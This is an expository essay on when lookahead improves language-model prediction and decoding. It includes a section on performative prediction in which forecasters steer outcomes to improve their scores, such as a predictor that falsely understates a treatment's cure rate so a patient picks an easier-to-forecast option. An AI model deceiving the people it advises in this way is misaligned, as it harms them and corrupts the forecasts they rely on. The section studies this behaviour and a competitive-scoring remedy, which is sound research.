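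A predictor may also need to track more than its next forecast. Suppose a machine always prints 0 next, then prints either all 1s or all 2s, depending on a hidden switch. The next-symbol forecast is the same for both switch positions, so a predictor that remembered only this forecast would lose the information about the switch that it needs one step later. In the theory of optimal prediction, a predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it should give to such hidden states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found belief states in the internal activity of transformers trained on next-token prediction. These states contained information about the entire future, beyond the next token.

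A model can anticipate later text in this way even when only the accuracy of its next prediction counts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with chess. Predicting a strong player's next move probably requires working out how the opponent could reply several moves later, but those later moves matter only for what they imply about the next one.

### Which premise each objection denies

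Since the conclusion follows from the premises, anyone who thinks that lookahead helps has to deny at least one of them.

The continuations might not come from h and random numbers alone. If a program looks up the lunch story on the web, it may find the real fruit. A second language model could repeat the real text if the story was in its training data. The random numbers could also be connected to the text. If another copy of the predictor wrote the story, and the lookahead happens to use the same sequence of random numbers, the rollout will match the story word for word. In all these cases, the continuation is evidence about the real text, like the page that the first reader turned.

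A calculation on the history h adds no information in the sense of the proof, because its result is a function of h. For example, if h contains a long multiplication and a calculator's answer improves a model's forecast, the model wasn't returning P(x | h) before it had the answer.

Maxwell's objection was of this kind. In the cheese poem, the rhyme scheme is already part of the history, so an optimal predictor would have given "marigold" the right probability without search. Maxwell's naive GPT had not taken the rhyme into account, and the search made up for that. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the more general point that an observer with limited computation can learn from data that a model generates from what it already has, even though by the usual theorems of information theory such data should add nothing.

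An experiment in which lookahead helps therefore doesn't contradict the proof, and it may not show that the continuations were useful. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) reports that models with lookahead did better on several tasks than ordinary transformers with more parameters. It also warns that on some tasks the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

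The first premise can also be read more weakly, with P(x | h) as the predictor's own coherent probability, which may differ from the true one. The same proof then shows that lookahead has no expected gain under the predictor's own probabilities. For example, the buyer who gives every wreck a 90% chance of being sound expects no gain from imagining inspections. She may be wrong, because a procedure that happened to lower her forecasts would make them more accurate.

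The proof also compares different forecasts q while the true distribution P stays fixed. If the forecast affects what comes next, as it did for the AI companies in Arun's example, P changes with q and the comparison is no longer valid.

Finally, lookahead can help when the goal is more than a good forecast of the next item. The beam search that found "dog barked" would be useful for finding a probable phrase even if every probability it started from were exactly right.

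## Lookahead for goals other than prediction

As with "dog barked", the most likely phrase may not begin with the most likely word. Suppose the fruit in the lunch story is an apple with probability 0.4, a pear with 0.3 and a banana with 0.3. The more likely article is "a", at 0.6, but the most likely phrase is "an apple". A writer who wants the most likely phrase must look ahead to the noun before choosing the article. Her forecast for "an" stays at 0.4 however far ahead she looks, but she now writes "an" instead of "a".

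### The most probable sequence

A decoder is a rule for turning next-token forecasts into text. Greedy selection, sampling and beam search are all decoders. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, worked out which decoders suit which goals, assuming that the forecasts have converged to the true probabilities. Their results therefore don't depend on lookahead correcting a bad forecast. Three of the goals they cover have different solutions in the lunch story:

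| Goal | Best output after "For lunch she ate" |
|---|---|
| Get the whole phrase right as often as possible | "an apple" |
| Get as many single words right as possible | "a apple" |
| Produce each phrase as often as the source does | "an apple" 40% of the time, "a pear" 30%, "a banana" 30% |

The second goal leads to the ungrammatical phrase "a apple" because it ignores whether the words fit together. "A" is right 60% of the time and "apple" 40%, so "a apple" gets 1.0 words right on average, compared with 0.8 for "an apple" and 0.9 for "a pear".

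For the first two goals, a decoder that might produce something other than a best output does worse than one that always produces a best output. This rules out sampling in nearly all cases. For the third goal, Trauger and Tewari measure the log loss of the decoder's output distribution on real sequences. A decoder that always produces the same phrase gives every other phrase a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the source ever varies. Plain sampling has the lowest possible loss. Many systems sample with a "temperature", which first sharpens or flattens the forecasts, but this is optimal only in the trivial cases where all sequences are equally likely or only one is possible. Trauger and Tewari conclude that finding a correct answer and producing new writing require different decoders.

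Finding the most likely sequence can take a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and any branch a decoder doesn't check might contain a better one. Trauger and Tewari proved that no decoder can guarantee the best output for every distribution in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

Looking further ahead can even make the result worse if the lookahead stops before the end of the sentence. Suppose three-word sentences begin with "Dogs" 60% of the time and "Cats" 40%. "Bark" follows "Dogs" with probability 0.55, and "loudly" always comes after that. "Chase" follows "Cats" with probability 0.9, and then "mice", "birds" and "string" are equally likely. Greedy selection produces "Dogs bark loudly", the most likely sentence, with probability 0.33. A decoder that compares two-word beginnings selects "Cats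 chase", at 0.36, over "Dogs bark", at 0.33, and then completes a sentence with probability 0.12.

Trauger and Tewari also ran simulations with random sources of up to eight symbols. When the goal was to get individual symbols right, decoders that looked ahead and then committed to one symbol at a time missed the best output about 10% of the time, even for short sequences from highly predictable sources. They did better at finding the most probable whole sequence.

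### A correct answer

The most probable text may be wrong. If most students make the same mistake in an algebra problem, an optimal predictor of their homework will predict that mistake. Suppose 70% of students start by expanding the brackets, and 20% of those get the right answer. The other 30% start by factorising, and 90% of those get it right. Someone who wants the right answer should factorise, and can find this out by running rollouts from each first step and marking the answers.

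Often nobody can grade the answers in advance. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own probability for a continuation in place of a grade. Its method, Predictive-Decoding, samples several continuations a few steps ahead and gives more weight to the more probable ones. It then draws one at random by weight, keeps only its first step, and repeats.

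In one example, a model in a simulated household has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. If it chooses each action by its immediate probability, it picks up a mobile phone on the way and then cannot pick up the clock. Rollouts reveal the problem before the model picks up the phone.

Predictive-Decoding raised the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 from 71.3% to 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 29.7% to 34.0% on the harder MATH set. On the household tasks, it raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter model from 19.4% to 44.0%. But the math runs took about 21 times as much computation as ordinary generation. A simpler method, generating eight full solutions and taking the most common answer, reached 80.9% on GSM8K with less than half the computation of Predictive-Decoding, but only 31.8% on MATH.

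Probability is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Ma and colleagues compared the model's greedy solutions with the most probable ones they could find. On GSM8K, the greedy solution was less probable by more than 0.01 in 76.5% of the wrong answers and 57.3% of the right ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 89.9% when the weights came from a separate model trained to judge solutions. These models are not optimal predictors, so better forecasts may explain some of the gains. The algebra example shows that rollouts would help with this goal even if the forecasts were perfect.

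### Text that must meet a constraint

Programs often have to generate text in a strict format, such as valid computer code. The usual method, masking, removes every token that would make a valid text impossible at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that masking ignores how likely each remaining token is to be followed by a valid continuation.

In the original lunch story, the phrases were "an apple" (0.3), "an orange" (0.1), "a pear" (0.4) and "a banana" (0.2). Suppose the fruit's name must contain the letter r, which leaves "an orange" and "a pear". Among those two phrases, "an" should have a probability of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. But masking keeps both articles, since each can still lead to a permitted fruit, so "an" stays at 0.4 and "an orange" is produced twice as often as it should be.

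*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact correction. Let S(h) be the probability that a text beginning with h will meet the constraint, and let hx be h with the item x added. Then

P(x | h, constraint met) = P(x | h) × S(hx) / S(h).

This follows from Bayes' rule. P(x | h) × S(hx) is the probability that x comes next and the text goes on to meet the constraint, and dividing by S(h) gives the probability of x among texts that meet it. In the example, S is 0.5 before the article, 0.25 after "an" and 0.667 after "a", so the probability of "an" changes from 0.4 to the correct value, 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.2.

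Conservation of expected evidence guarantees that the corrected probabilities add up to 1. Meeting the constraint is a fixed event, so its probability S(h) equals the average of S(hx) over the possible next items. Without a constraint, S is 1 everywhere and the correction changes nothing.

Masking can distort even a simple source. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), 17 strings satisfy a grammar and should all be equally likely, but masking favours some over others. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and another checks them. Computing S exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, so a program usually has to estimate it.

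### A value for the rest of the text

Many goals are a matter of degree. Suppose each complete text y has a reward R(y). One common way to train chat systems is to seek a high average reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its original distribution P, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. The best distribution for this goal gives each text a probability proportional to P(y) × exp(R(y)). For the next item, this means

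new probability of x = P(x | h) × W(hx) / W(h),

where W(h) is the average of exp(R) over all the ways the text might continue from h. For example, suppose an editor gives "a pear" a reward of 0.69 and the other phrases zero. Since exp(0.69) is 2, W is 1.67 after "a" and 1 after "an". The probability of "a" therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.714, although the reward is for the fruit. A constraint is the special case in which R is zero for permitted texts and minus infinity for all others, so that W equals S.

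Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, express the same relation with logarithms. An energy-based model gives each whole sequence a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If the score is a sum of local scores r(h, x), one for each item, the correct score for choosing the next item is

q(h, x) = r(h, x) + V(hx).

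V(h) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q(h, x)) over all possible next items x. No V is added for an item that ends the text. V(h) measures the value of everything that could follow h, so a model that uses q looks ahead.

For plain prediction, the local score is log P(x | h). At the last position, the exponentials of these scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so V = log 1 = 0. Adding this zero to the scores one position earlier leaves them unchanged, so V is zero there too, and the same holds back to the start. Lookahead therefore multiplies every next item's probability by exp(0) = 1. In the lunch story, the probabilities of the fruits add up to 1 after "an" and also after "a", so lookahead doesn't change the probability of either article.

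Blondel and colleagues also proved that training on next-token forecasts has the same lowest possible loss as training an energy-based model on whole sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently short-sighted because it always gives the model the document's own earlier words. The proof implies that the problem is reaching the lowest loss, since a model that reached it would have learned V. But the proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, and the supporting experiments used tiny models. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a real network must compress a potentially complicated sum over futures into a function of the past.

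### Pyrite and hematite

In 2019, Steve Byrnes described how a search for plausible text could lead a predictor to the wrong word. In his example, an operator asks the predictor to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then gives it journal articles about whichever material it named. Articles about pyrite tend to be strange and confusing, while those about hematite are clear. Byrnes suspected that a system would favour hematite if it compared each answer together with the articles that follow, because the hematite text would be more coherent as a whole.

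Suppose the predictor gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4. Any of 100 equally likely articles may follow "pyrite", so each of those full texts has a probability of 0.006. Only two equally likely articles may follow "hematite", so each of those has a probability of 0.2. A search for the most likely full text therefore selects "hematite", even though "pyrite" is the more likely word.

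A milder preference for predictable text has almost the same effect. If each text's reward is the logarithm of its probability, the formula for rewards squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The squared probabilities sum to 0.0036 for the 100 pyrite texts and 0.08 for the two hematite texts, so the probability of "pyrite" falls from 60% to 4.3%.

A commenter called interstice objected that this reasoning is inconsistent. If a predictor treats a pyrite article as certain to follow the answer "pyrite", and accounts for such articles being confusing, the confusion is no reason to disfavor "pyrite". Each article is improbable only because there are so many, and together they still have a probability of 0.6. The commenter recommended sampling from the model's distribution, which would produce "pyrite" 60% of the time.

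Byrnes agreed that the reasoning was illogical, but thought a system built on heuristics might reason that way anyway. It might, for instance, judge the plausibility of only a handful of specific stories. If it kept the ten most probable texts, it would have both hematite texts but only eight of the pyrite texts, and hematite would account for 89% of the remaining probability. Byrnes compared this to a common human error. Someone who thinks X is likely and Y unlikely, then learns that X causes Y, should sometimes raise her probability for Y but may lower her probability for X instead.

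interstice replied that a consistent distribution is not hard to build, since even a simple network trained to predict the next word defines one. This seems right for the forecasts themselves. If 60% of the documents in the training data continue with "pyrite", a model that gave it only 11% would have an expected log loss of 1.39 on that word instead of 0.67, and training would correct it. Byrnes's concern remains for a system that adds a search to its forecasts, like Maxwell's amplified predictor.

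### Forecasts that affect events

Byrnes's example also differs from ordinary text prediction because the predictor's answer determines which articles it receives. Like Arun's example of the AI companies, it violates the premise that a forecast has no effect on what comes next. Hudson (2024) discusses such cases as "performative prediction" in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If she announces less than 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If she announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and it has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both fixed points, meaning that each matches the chance of failure it brings about. Both are therefore calibrated, but her expected log loss is 0.325 if she announces 10% and 0.056 if she announces 99%. A forecaster who cared only about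 her score would announce 99% and set off a run on the bank.

Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once people acted on it. In a later version of the paper, Hudson (2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because it leads to the extra care, and any other forecast is too low because it doesn't. Ordinary training would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that chose the forecast with the best expected score would predict exactly 70%, so the patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die.

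A predictor might also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without trying to improve its score. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical system that forecasts by running a beam search over stories about the future. In these stories, an important person consults another predictor, which has a record of being right, and acts on its forecast. The search discards stories in which that forecast fails, because they are improbable given the record. It keeps stories in which the forecast makes itself true, and it can do this even if the system has no model of itself.

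### What training on fixed text rewards

Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for trying to make later text easier to predict, because its forecasts have no effect on that text. Suppose a model raised its forecast for "hematite" because articles that continue with that word are easier to predict. If the document continued with "pyrite", the model would have a higher loss on that word and would still have to predict the confusing article that followed. In a similar example from interstice, a model predicts a law about potatoes, but the text is about corn. Training then makes "corn" more probable, regardless of any other effect the forecast might have.

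A transformer can still do calculations at one word that help it predict later words, because it can reuse the results at later positions. Those calculations don't alter the document. The protection ends when a model trains on text it generated itself, since each word it outputs then becomes part of the history for the next.

The lack of a reward for steering events doesn't prove that a model will never do it. Hudson lists four ways it could arise:

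- The model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Some other selection process might favour models that steer. Developers may keep the best-scoring models from a large population, or customers may buy the predictors with the best records.
- A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once people use it in a setting where its forecasts have effects.
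- Developers might build powerful models by a method other than gradual adjustment of the weights.

Hudson doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. The first is similar to Maxwell's concern about learned search, but here the search would choose among forecasts by their effects, whereas a beam search for a rhyme only helps the model guess what an author has already written.

### Competition between predictors

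One possible remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then what will happen if people take a particular action. Each forecast takes people's response as given, so it can no longer come true by causing that response.

But conditional forecasts give a predictor another way to steer. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments and asks a predictor how likely each is to cure her. The first cures 50% of patients and the second 25%. If the predictor is honest, she chooses the first, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.693. If it claims that the first cures only 20%, she chooses the second, and the predictor's honest forecast of 25% for that treatment has an expected loss of 0.562. Nobody discovers the false claim, because she never takes the first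 treatment. Hudson takes these numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one predictor advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much better it does than the others. An outcome that is easy for one predictor to forecast is easy for the others too, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the patient towards it. The patient believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor claims 20% for the first treatment and the other honestly gives 50%, she chooses that treatment. The first predictor then has an expected loss of 0.916, compared with 0.693 for the other. If both claim 20%, either can beat the other by switching to 50%. Exaggerating the second treatment's prospects doesn't work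 either, because the patient would choose that treatment and an honest rival would have the better forecast.

Hudson proved that the patient gets the better treatment whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, and that only scoring rules of this competitive kind can guarantee that result. The proof assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities. Forecasts for the treatment the patient doesn't choose may still be somewhat inaccurate.

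Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with good forecasts. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on the decision, so it directly rewarded steering that decision. Models trained this way became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions increased and the decision maker's results kept improving.

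In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for steering reduced the behaviour, but competition between two different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further. Competition between exact copies worked only about as well as removing the reward. Because Hudson built the incentive to steer into the simulation, these experiments test the remedy but provide no evidence about how often steering would arise in models trained on ordinary text.

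## Why the argument does not cover predictors with limited computation

Lookahead can help even when the only goal is to forecast the next item of a text that the forecast cannot affect. The proof that it cannot help assumes that the predictor returns exactly P(x | h). A trained network returns an approximation, and it may be unable to work out the next item even when the history determines it.

### A number to factor

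A text might read "8633, written as a product of two primes, smaller first, is". The next item is 89, because 8633 is 89 × 97. If the author makes no mistakes and each number is a single item, P(89 | h) is 1 and an optimal predictor has zero loss.

Now take a predictor that can multiply but not factor. The smaller factor must be less than the square root of 8633, which is about 92.9, and there are 24 primes in that range. If the predictor can't tell them apart, it gives each a probability of 1/24 and has a loss of ln 24 ≈ 3.18 nats.

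The predictor can do better by trying the candidates. Since 83 × 104 is 8632 and 83 × 105 is 8715, 83 is not a factor. But 89 × 97 is 8633, so the predictor can now give 89 a probability of 1, and its loss falls to zero. It used only the history and its ability to multiply. The premises about the source of the continuations, the goal and the effect of the forecast all hold here, but the premise that the predictor was returning P(x | h) before it tried the candidates is false.

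The author may not have had to factor anything, since she could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses this difference between writing a text and predicting it, and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on murder mysteries. To predict the criminal's name when the book reveals it, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it, while the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the evidence.

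In the 2020 discussion, Maxwell proposed a test with the same structure. He suggested training a transformer on travelling salesman problems, where it would predict the shortest route through all the cities on a map, one city at a time. He wanted problems where the greedy approach gives a poor route. The map determines the next city, but no known method finds it quickly for every large map.

### Why counting rollouts changes nothing

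Suppose the predictor that can't factor generates rollouts by drawing a first factor from its forecast and then choosing the whole number that brings the product closest to 8633. It will produce "83 × 104", "79 × 109" and, one time in 24, "89 × 97". In a million rollouts, 89 will therefore be the first factor about 1/24 of the time, which is the probability the forecast already gave it.

The same is true of any model that generates text item by item from its own forecasts, however bad they are. Let Q stand for the model's forecasts. It produces x followed by y with probability Q(x | h) × Q(y | hx). Its forecasts after x add up to 1, so summing over every possible y gives

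Q(x | h) × 1 = Q(x | h).

For longer continuations, one can sum out the last item, then the one before it, and so on back to x. Such a model is coherent by construction, so an untrained network with random weights satisfies the equation as exactly as GPT-3 does.

In this sense, every model has "priced in" the futures it predicts, to use nostalgebraist's phrase, so this is not evidence that its forecast is good. The phrase makes sense as a point about an optimal predictor because such a predictor assigns the right probabilities to those futures.

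### What lookahead has to add

The rollouts become useful once something filters them. If a program multiplies out each pair and discards those that don't give 8633, only rollouts that begin with 89 remain. The probability that at least one rollout survives is 88% with 50 rollouts and 98.6% with 100. The gain comes from the multiplication, since a printed list of primes would supply the candidates just as well.

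A second model can replace the multiplication, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, where a separate model judged solutions to math problems. Sometimes the same model can do this if it is asked a different question. For example, the model that gives "an" a probability of 0.7 in the lunch story may give the correct probabilities for the four fruits when asked which one the woman ate. Those probabilities imply 0.4 for "an", and using that value instead would lower the expected log loss from 0.865 to 0.673.

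A person filling the gap in the gate story can start with the animal, whereas a rollout must generate the article first. A model's forecasts are coherent by construction only within a single order of items, so its forecasts in two different orders can disagree, and one may be better.

A predictor can also use lookahead to apply a correction fitted to data. For example, a programmer might compare a model's forecasts with real poems and find that words whose rollouts rarely reach a rhyme occur a third as often as the model predicts. She could then lower the forecasts for those words and rescale the rest. She learned about the error from the poems and uses the rollouts only to identify which words to correct.

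Maxwell's beam search adds an assumption instead. Suppose the naive model gives "orange" a probability of 0.6 and "marigold" 0.1 in the cheese poem, and the most likely completion of the couplet has a probability of 0.01 after "orange" and 0.5 after "marigold". Rollouts would return the original 0.6 and 0.1. Beam search compares 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and ranks "marigold" higher. It favours words that make the following text easy to predict. Poets who need a rhyme also favour such words, so the forecast improves.

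In Byrnes's example, the same preference favours "hematite" over "pyrite" and makes the forecast worse. Maxwell's example therefore shows that a particular assumption about authors suits rhyming verse, not that a model can improve by using its own expectations more thoroughly. Whether the assumption suits text in general is an empirical question.

### The restriction in the original argument

None of this contradicts Krueger and nostalgebraist, because both restricted their claim to a predictor that is already optimal, and Maxwell's network is suboptimal.

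Another participant, who worked on language models, pointed out that a transformer does the same amount of computation for every token. A network that predicts "89" in a single pass can use no more computation than it uses to predict a comma. The participant suggested training models to "ponder" for longer when they need to, and expected any objective that rewards better predictions to encourage some form of lookahead or pondering.

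nostalgebraist had doubted that a network would divide its work between an otherwise good predictor and a search on top of it. For factoring, that division is natural, because proposing candidates and multiplying them are both much easier than finding the factors directly. Ordinary prose rarely offers such a cheap and decisive test. Nothing in the story of the gate allows a predictor to verify that the animal is an elephant.

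A commenter under Byrnes's 2019 post had made a similar distinction. A system that only learns the probability of the next token given the history gains no information by looking ahead, the commenter wrote, but a more complicated system might. If it searches for explanations of the history, plausible futures might help it find them. If it has learned to fill blanks anywhere in a text, it could check its forecasts against its own predictions in the other direction. The factoring predictor could do this, since it can fill the blank in "89 × 97 = __" even though it can't fill the blanks in "8633 = __ × __".

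The comment also weakens interstice's objection that Byrnes's predictor reasons inconsistently. It is hard for a predictor to be even approximately Bayesian if it accounts for more structure the longer it computes. It may detect that two of its probabilities conflict but have no rule for deciding which to change.

### Learning by calculation

Standard probability theory does not allow a coherent reasoner to be unsure whether 89 divides 8633. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must give B at least as high a probability as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

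I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking was among those who proposed a weaker requirement. In 1967 he suggested relaxing the rule until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This lets her be unsure of a calculation's result and then learn it by calculating.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a computer running a known program to distinguish uncertainty due to limited computation from ordinary uncertainty about unobserved facts. Someone may be unsure of the program's output because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether a distant digit of π is even, and she hasn't worked it out. She can resolve that uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation.

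Conservation of expected evidence can still hold if the reasoner treats a calculation like the mechanic's inspection. Before the predictor checks whether 83 is a factor, it gives each of the 24 primes a probability of 1/24. If 83 is a factor, which has a probability of 1/24, the probability of 89 falls to zero. If it is not, the probability of 89 rises to 1/23. The expected probability of 89 after the check is therefore 23/24 × 1/23 = 1/24, so the expected update is zero.

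Yet the check is useful. Under the predictor's own probabilities, it lowers the expected log loss from 3.18 to 3.00, and checking all the candidates lowers it to zero. These checks would give an optimal predictor no new information, but their results are uncertain under this predictor's probabilities.

### Logical induction

If the rule is relaxed until a proof arrives, a reasoner still needs a standard for which probabilities to hold in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow process supplies it with proven theorems. The probabilities serve as prices for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. Traders may buy and sell at these prices but must compute their trades in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number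 of days.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker form of the requirement behind the Dutch book arguments, because it protects the reasoner only against bookmakers who can find their bets efficiently. The paper gives an algorithm that satisfies the weaker requirement.

If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7. When it later computes the digit, that probability rises to 1 or falls to 0. It assigns these two outcomes probabilities of about 10% and 90%, so the expected change is zero.

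A theorem called "no expected net update" makes this general. Consider a list of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out efficiently, and let φ_n be the sentence for day n. Let m be a later day fixed by a simple rule, such as m = 2n. Write P_n for the inductor's probability on day n and E_n for its expectation on that day. Then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_m(φ_n)] → 0 as n grows.

A trader could exploit a persistent gap roughly as follows. Suppose a sentence's price is 30 cents today, but the inductor's expected price for it on day m is 40 cents. The trader buys the sentence for 30 cents and sells, for 40 cents, a promise to pay whatever the sentence's price is on day m. On day m, the trader sells the sentence for exactly the amount owed and keeps the 10 cents. If gaps like this kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

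Gaps on a finite number of days, however, yield only a finite profit, which the standard permits. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. So the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, such as a claim about the factors of 8633 today. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how soon the good behaviour begins are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, which a predictor has to do when it could spend time looking ahead. A transformer with fixed weights does a fixed amount of computation per token and has no later days on which to improve.

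Logical inductors also satisfy a version of the reflection principle. On the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, an inductor gives that sentence a probability of at least about p now. This version allows for sentences about the inductor itself, such as "On day m, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the inductor will give the sentence 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the inductor should reject it today, whereas van Fraassen's principle would require a probability of at least 0.5.

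### Usable information

A logical inductor goes on thinking indefinitely. For a predictor with fixed limits, one can ask instead how much of the information in a history it is able to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors that an agent is able to run. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y when given X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest without X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

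I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

This equals the ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be much less if V is smaller. In a textbook that uses each of the 24 primes equally often as the smaller factor, the printed product carries 3.18 nats of information about that factor. Some predictors can use none of this information. A predictor that looks only at the last digit can rule out 2 and 5 for 8633, which leaves 22 primes and a loss of 3.09 nats. A predictor that tests every candidate can use all of the information.

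Calculation can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common method whose public key anyone may know. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text carry the same information about, say, the message's topic. But a person or an ordinary language program can use almost none of the information in the encrypted message, so decrypting it creates usable information.

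The limits need not be as severe as those in cryptography. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain plenty of information about something while a linear predictor can use very little of it. For example, the results of two coin tosses determine whether the coins match, which is 0.693 nats of information. A predictor that only adds up a separate contribution from each coin can't use any of this information, because seeing one coin leaves a match as likely as not. If a program gives the predictor a third number that is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they don't, the predictor can use all of it.

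The usable information in a set of rollouts is how much they lower the best achievable loss for a predictor that already has the history. This is zero when computation is unlimited, as the proof for optimal predictors shows. It can be positive when computation is limited, as in the factoring example once the set V includes predictors that multiply two numbers given in their input. It can't be negative as long as V includes predictors that ignore the rollouts. Maxwell's amplified predictor can ignore them by giving the search a weight of zero in the average.

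A narrower version of Krueger's argument still holds under this definition. Adding lookahead to the best predictor in V can't lower its loss if the resulting predictor is also in V, because the best predictor already has the lowest loss in V. An outside program can help by using computation that V doesn't allow, such as running the network a thousand times to predict one word or calling a calculator.

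Real networks rarely predict as well as their size allows, because their training data is finite and training doesn't find the best weights. A network may therefore benefit even from lookahead that it had room to perform internally. Maxwell expected training to close this gap by building a search into the weights. When asked why training would find such an improvement, he answered that it probably depends on complicated details of how the loss varies with the weights. Krueger's argument fails for predictors with limited computation, which leaves Maxwell's prediction possible but doesn't make it likely.

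### The order of a text

Usable information can also be far greater in one direction than in the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

An optimal predictor has the same total loss on "89, 97, 8633" as on "8633, 89, 97", because the total depends only on the probability of the whole combination, not on its order. For a predictor with limited computation, the second order is harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that if suitable one-way functions exist, the best efficient predictor has a higher total loss in the harder order, and that the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the length.

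An efficient model that predicts well in the easy order must therefore violate Bayes' theorem if it also predicts in the hard one. For example, the factoring predictor gives 8633 a probability of 1 after "89 × 97 =" and a probability of zero after any other pair of primes. By Bayes' theorem, it should then give 89 and 97 a probability of 1 as the factors when given 8633, but its direct forecast for 89 is 1/24. A search that uses predictions in the easy order to correct those in the hard order removes the conflict.

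The paper also reports experiments on transformers that predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Under rule 30, the model could use the starting row to predict the row eight steps later with the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the later row, its loss stayed above the minimum.

In a further experiment, the model had to predict the row after four steps with some of the 32 starting cells hidden. With k cells hidden, the lowest possible loss is k bits. The model approached this loss, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with k. This is expected if the model tried all 2^k possible starting rows and discarded those that conflicted with the output so far, as the factoring predictor does with its 24 primes. The loss alone can't establish that the model worked this way.

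Chess games show a milder difference. Predicting the final position from the moves is straightforward, while predicting the moves from the final position requires reconstructing the game. Models trained with the final position first had a higher loss, but they were later better at judging which side had the advantage and equally good at chess puzzles. At small computing budgets, the difference in loss disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

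### When more computation is not enough

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* divides the information in data into a part that a predictor with limited computation can learn and a part that looks random to it. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the paper chooses the one with the smallest sum of its own length and its expected loss on the data, both in bits. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure a predictor can extract in the time allowed. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the unpredictability that remains.

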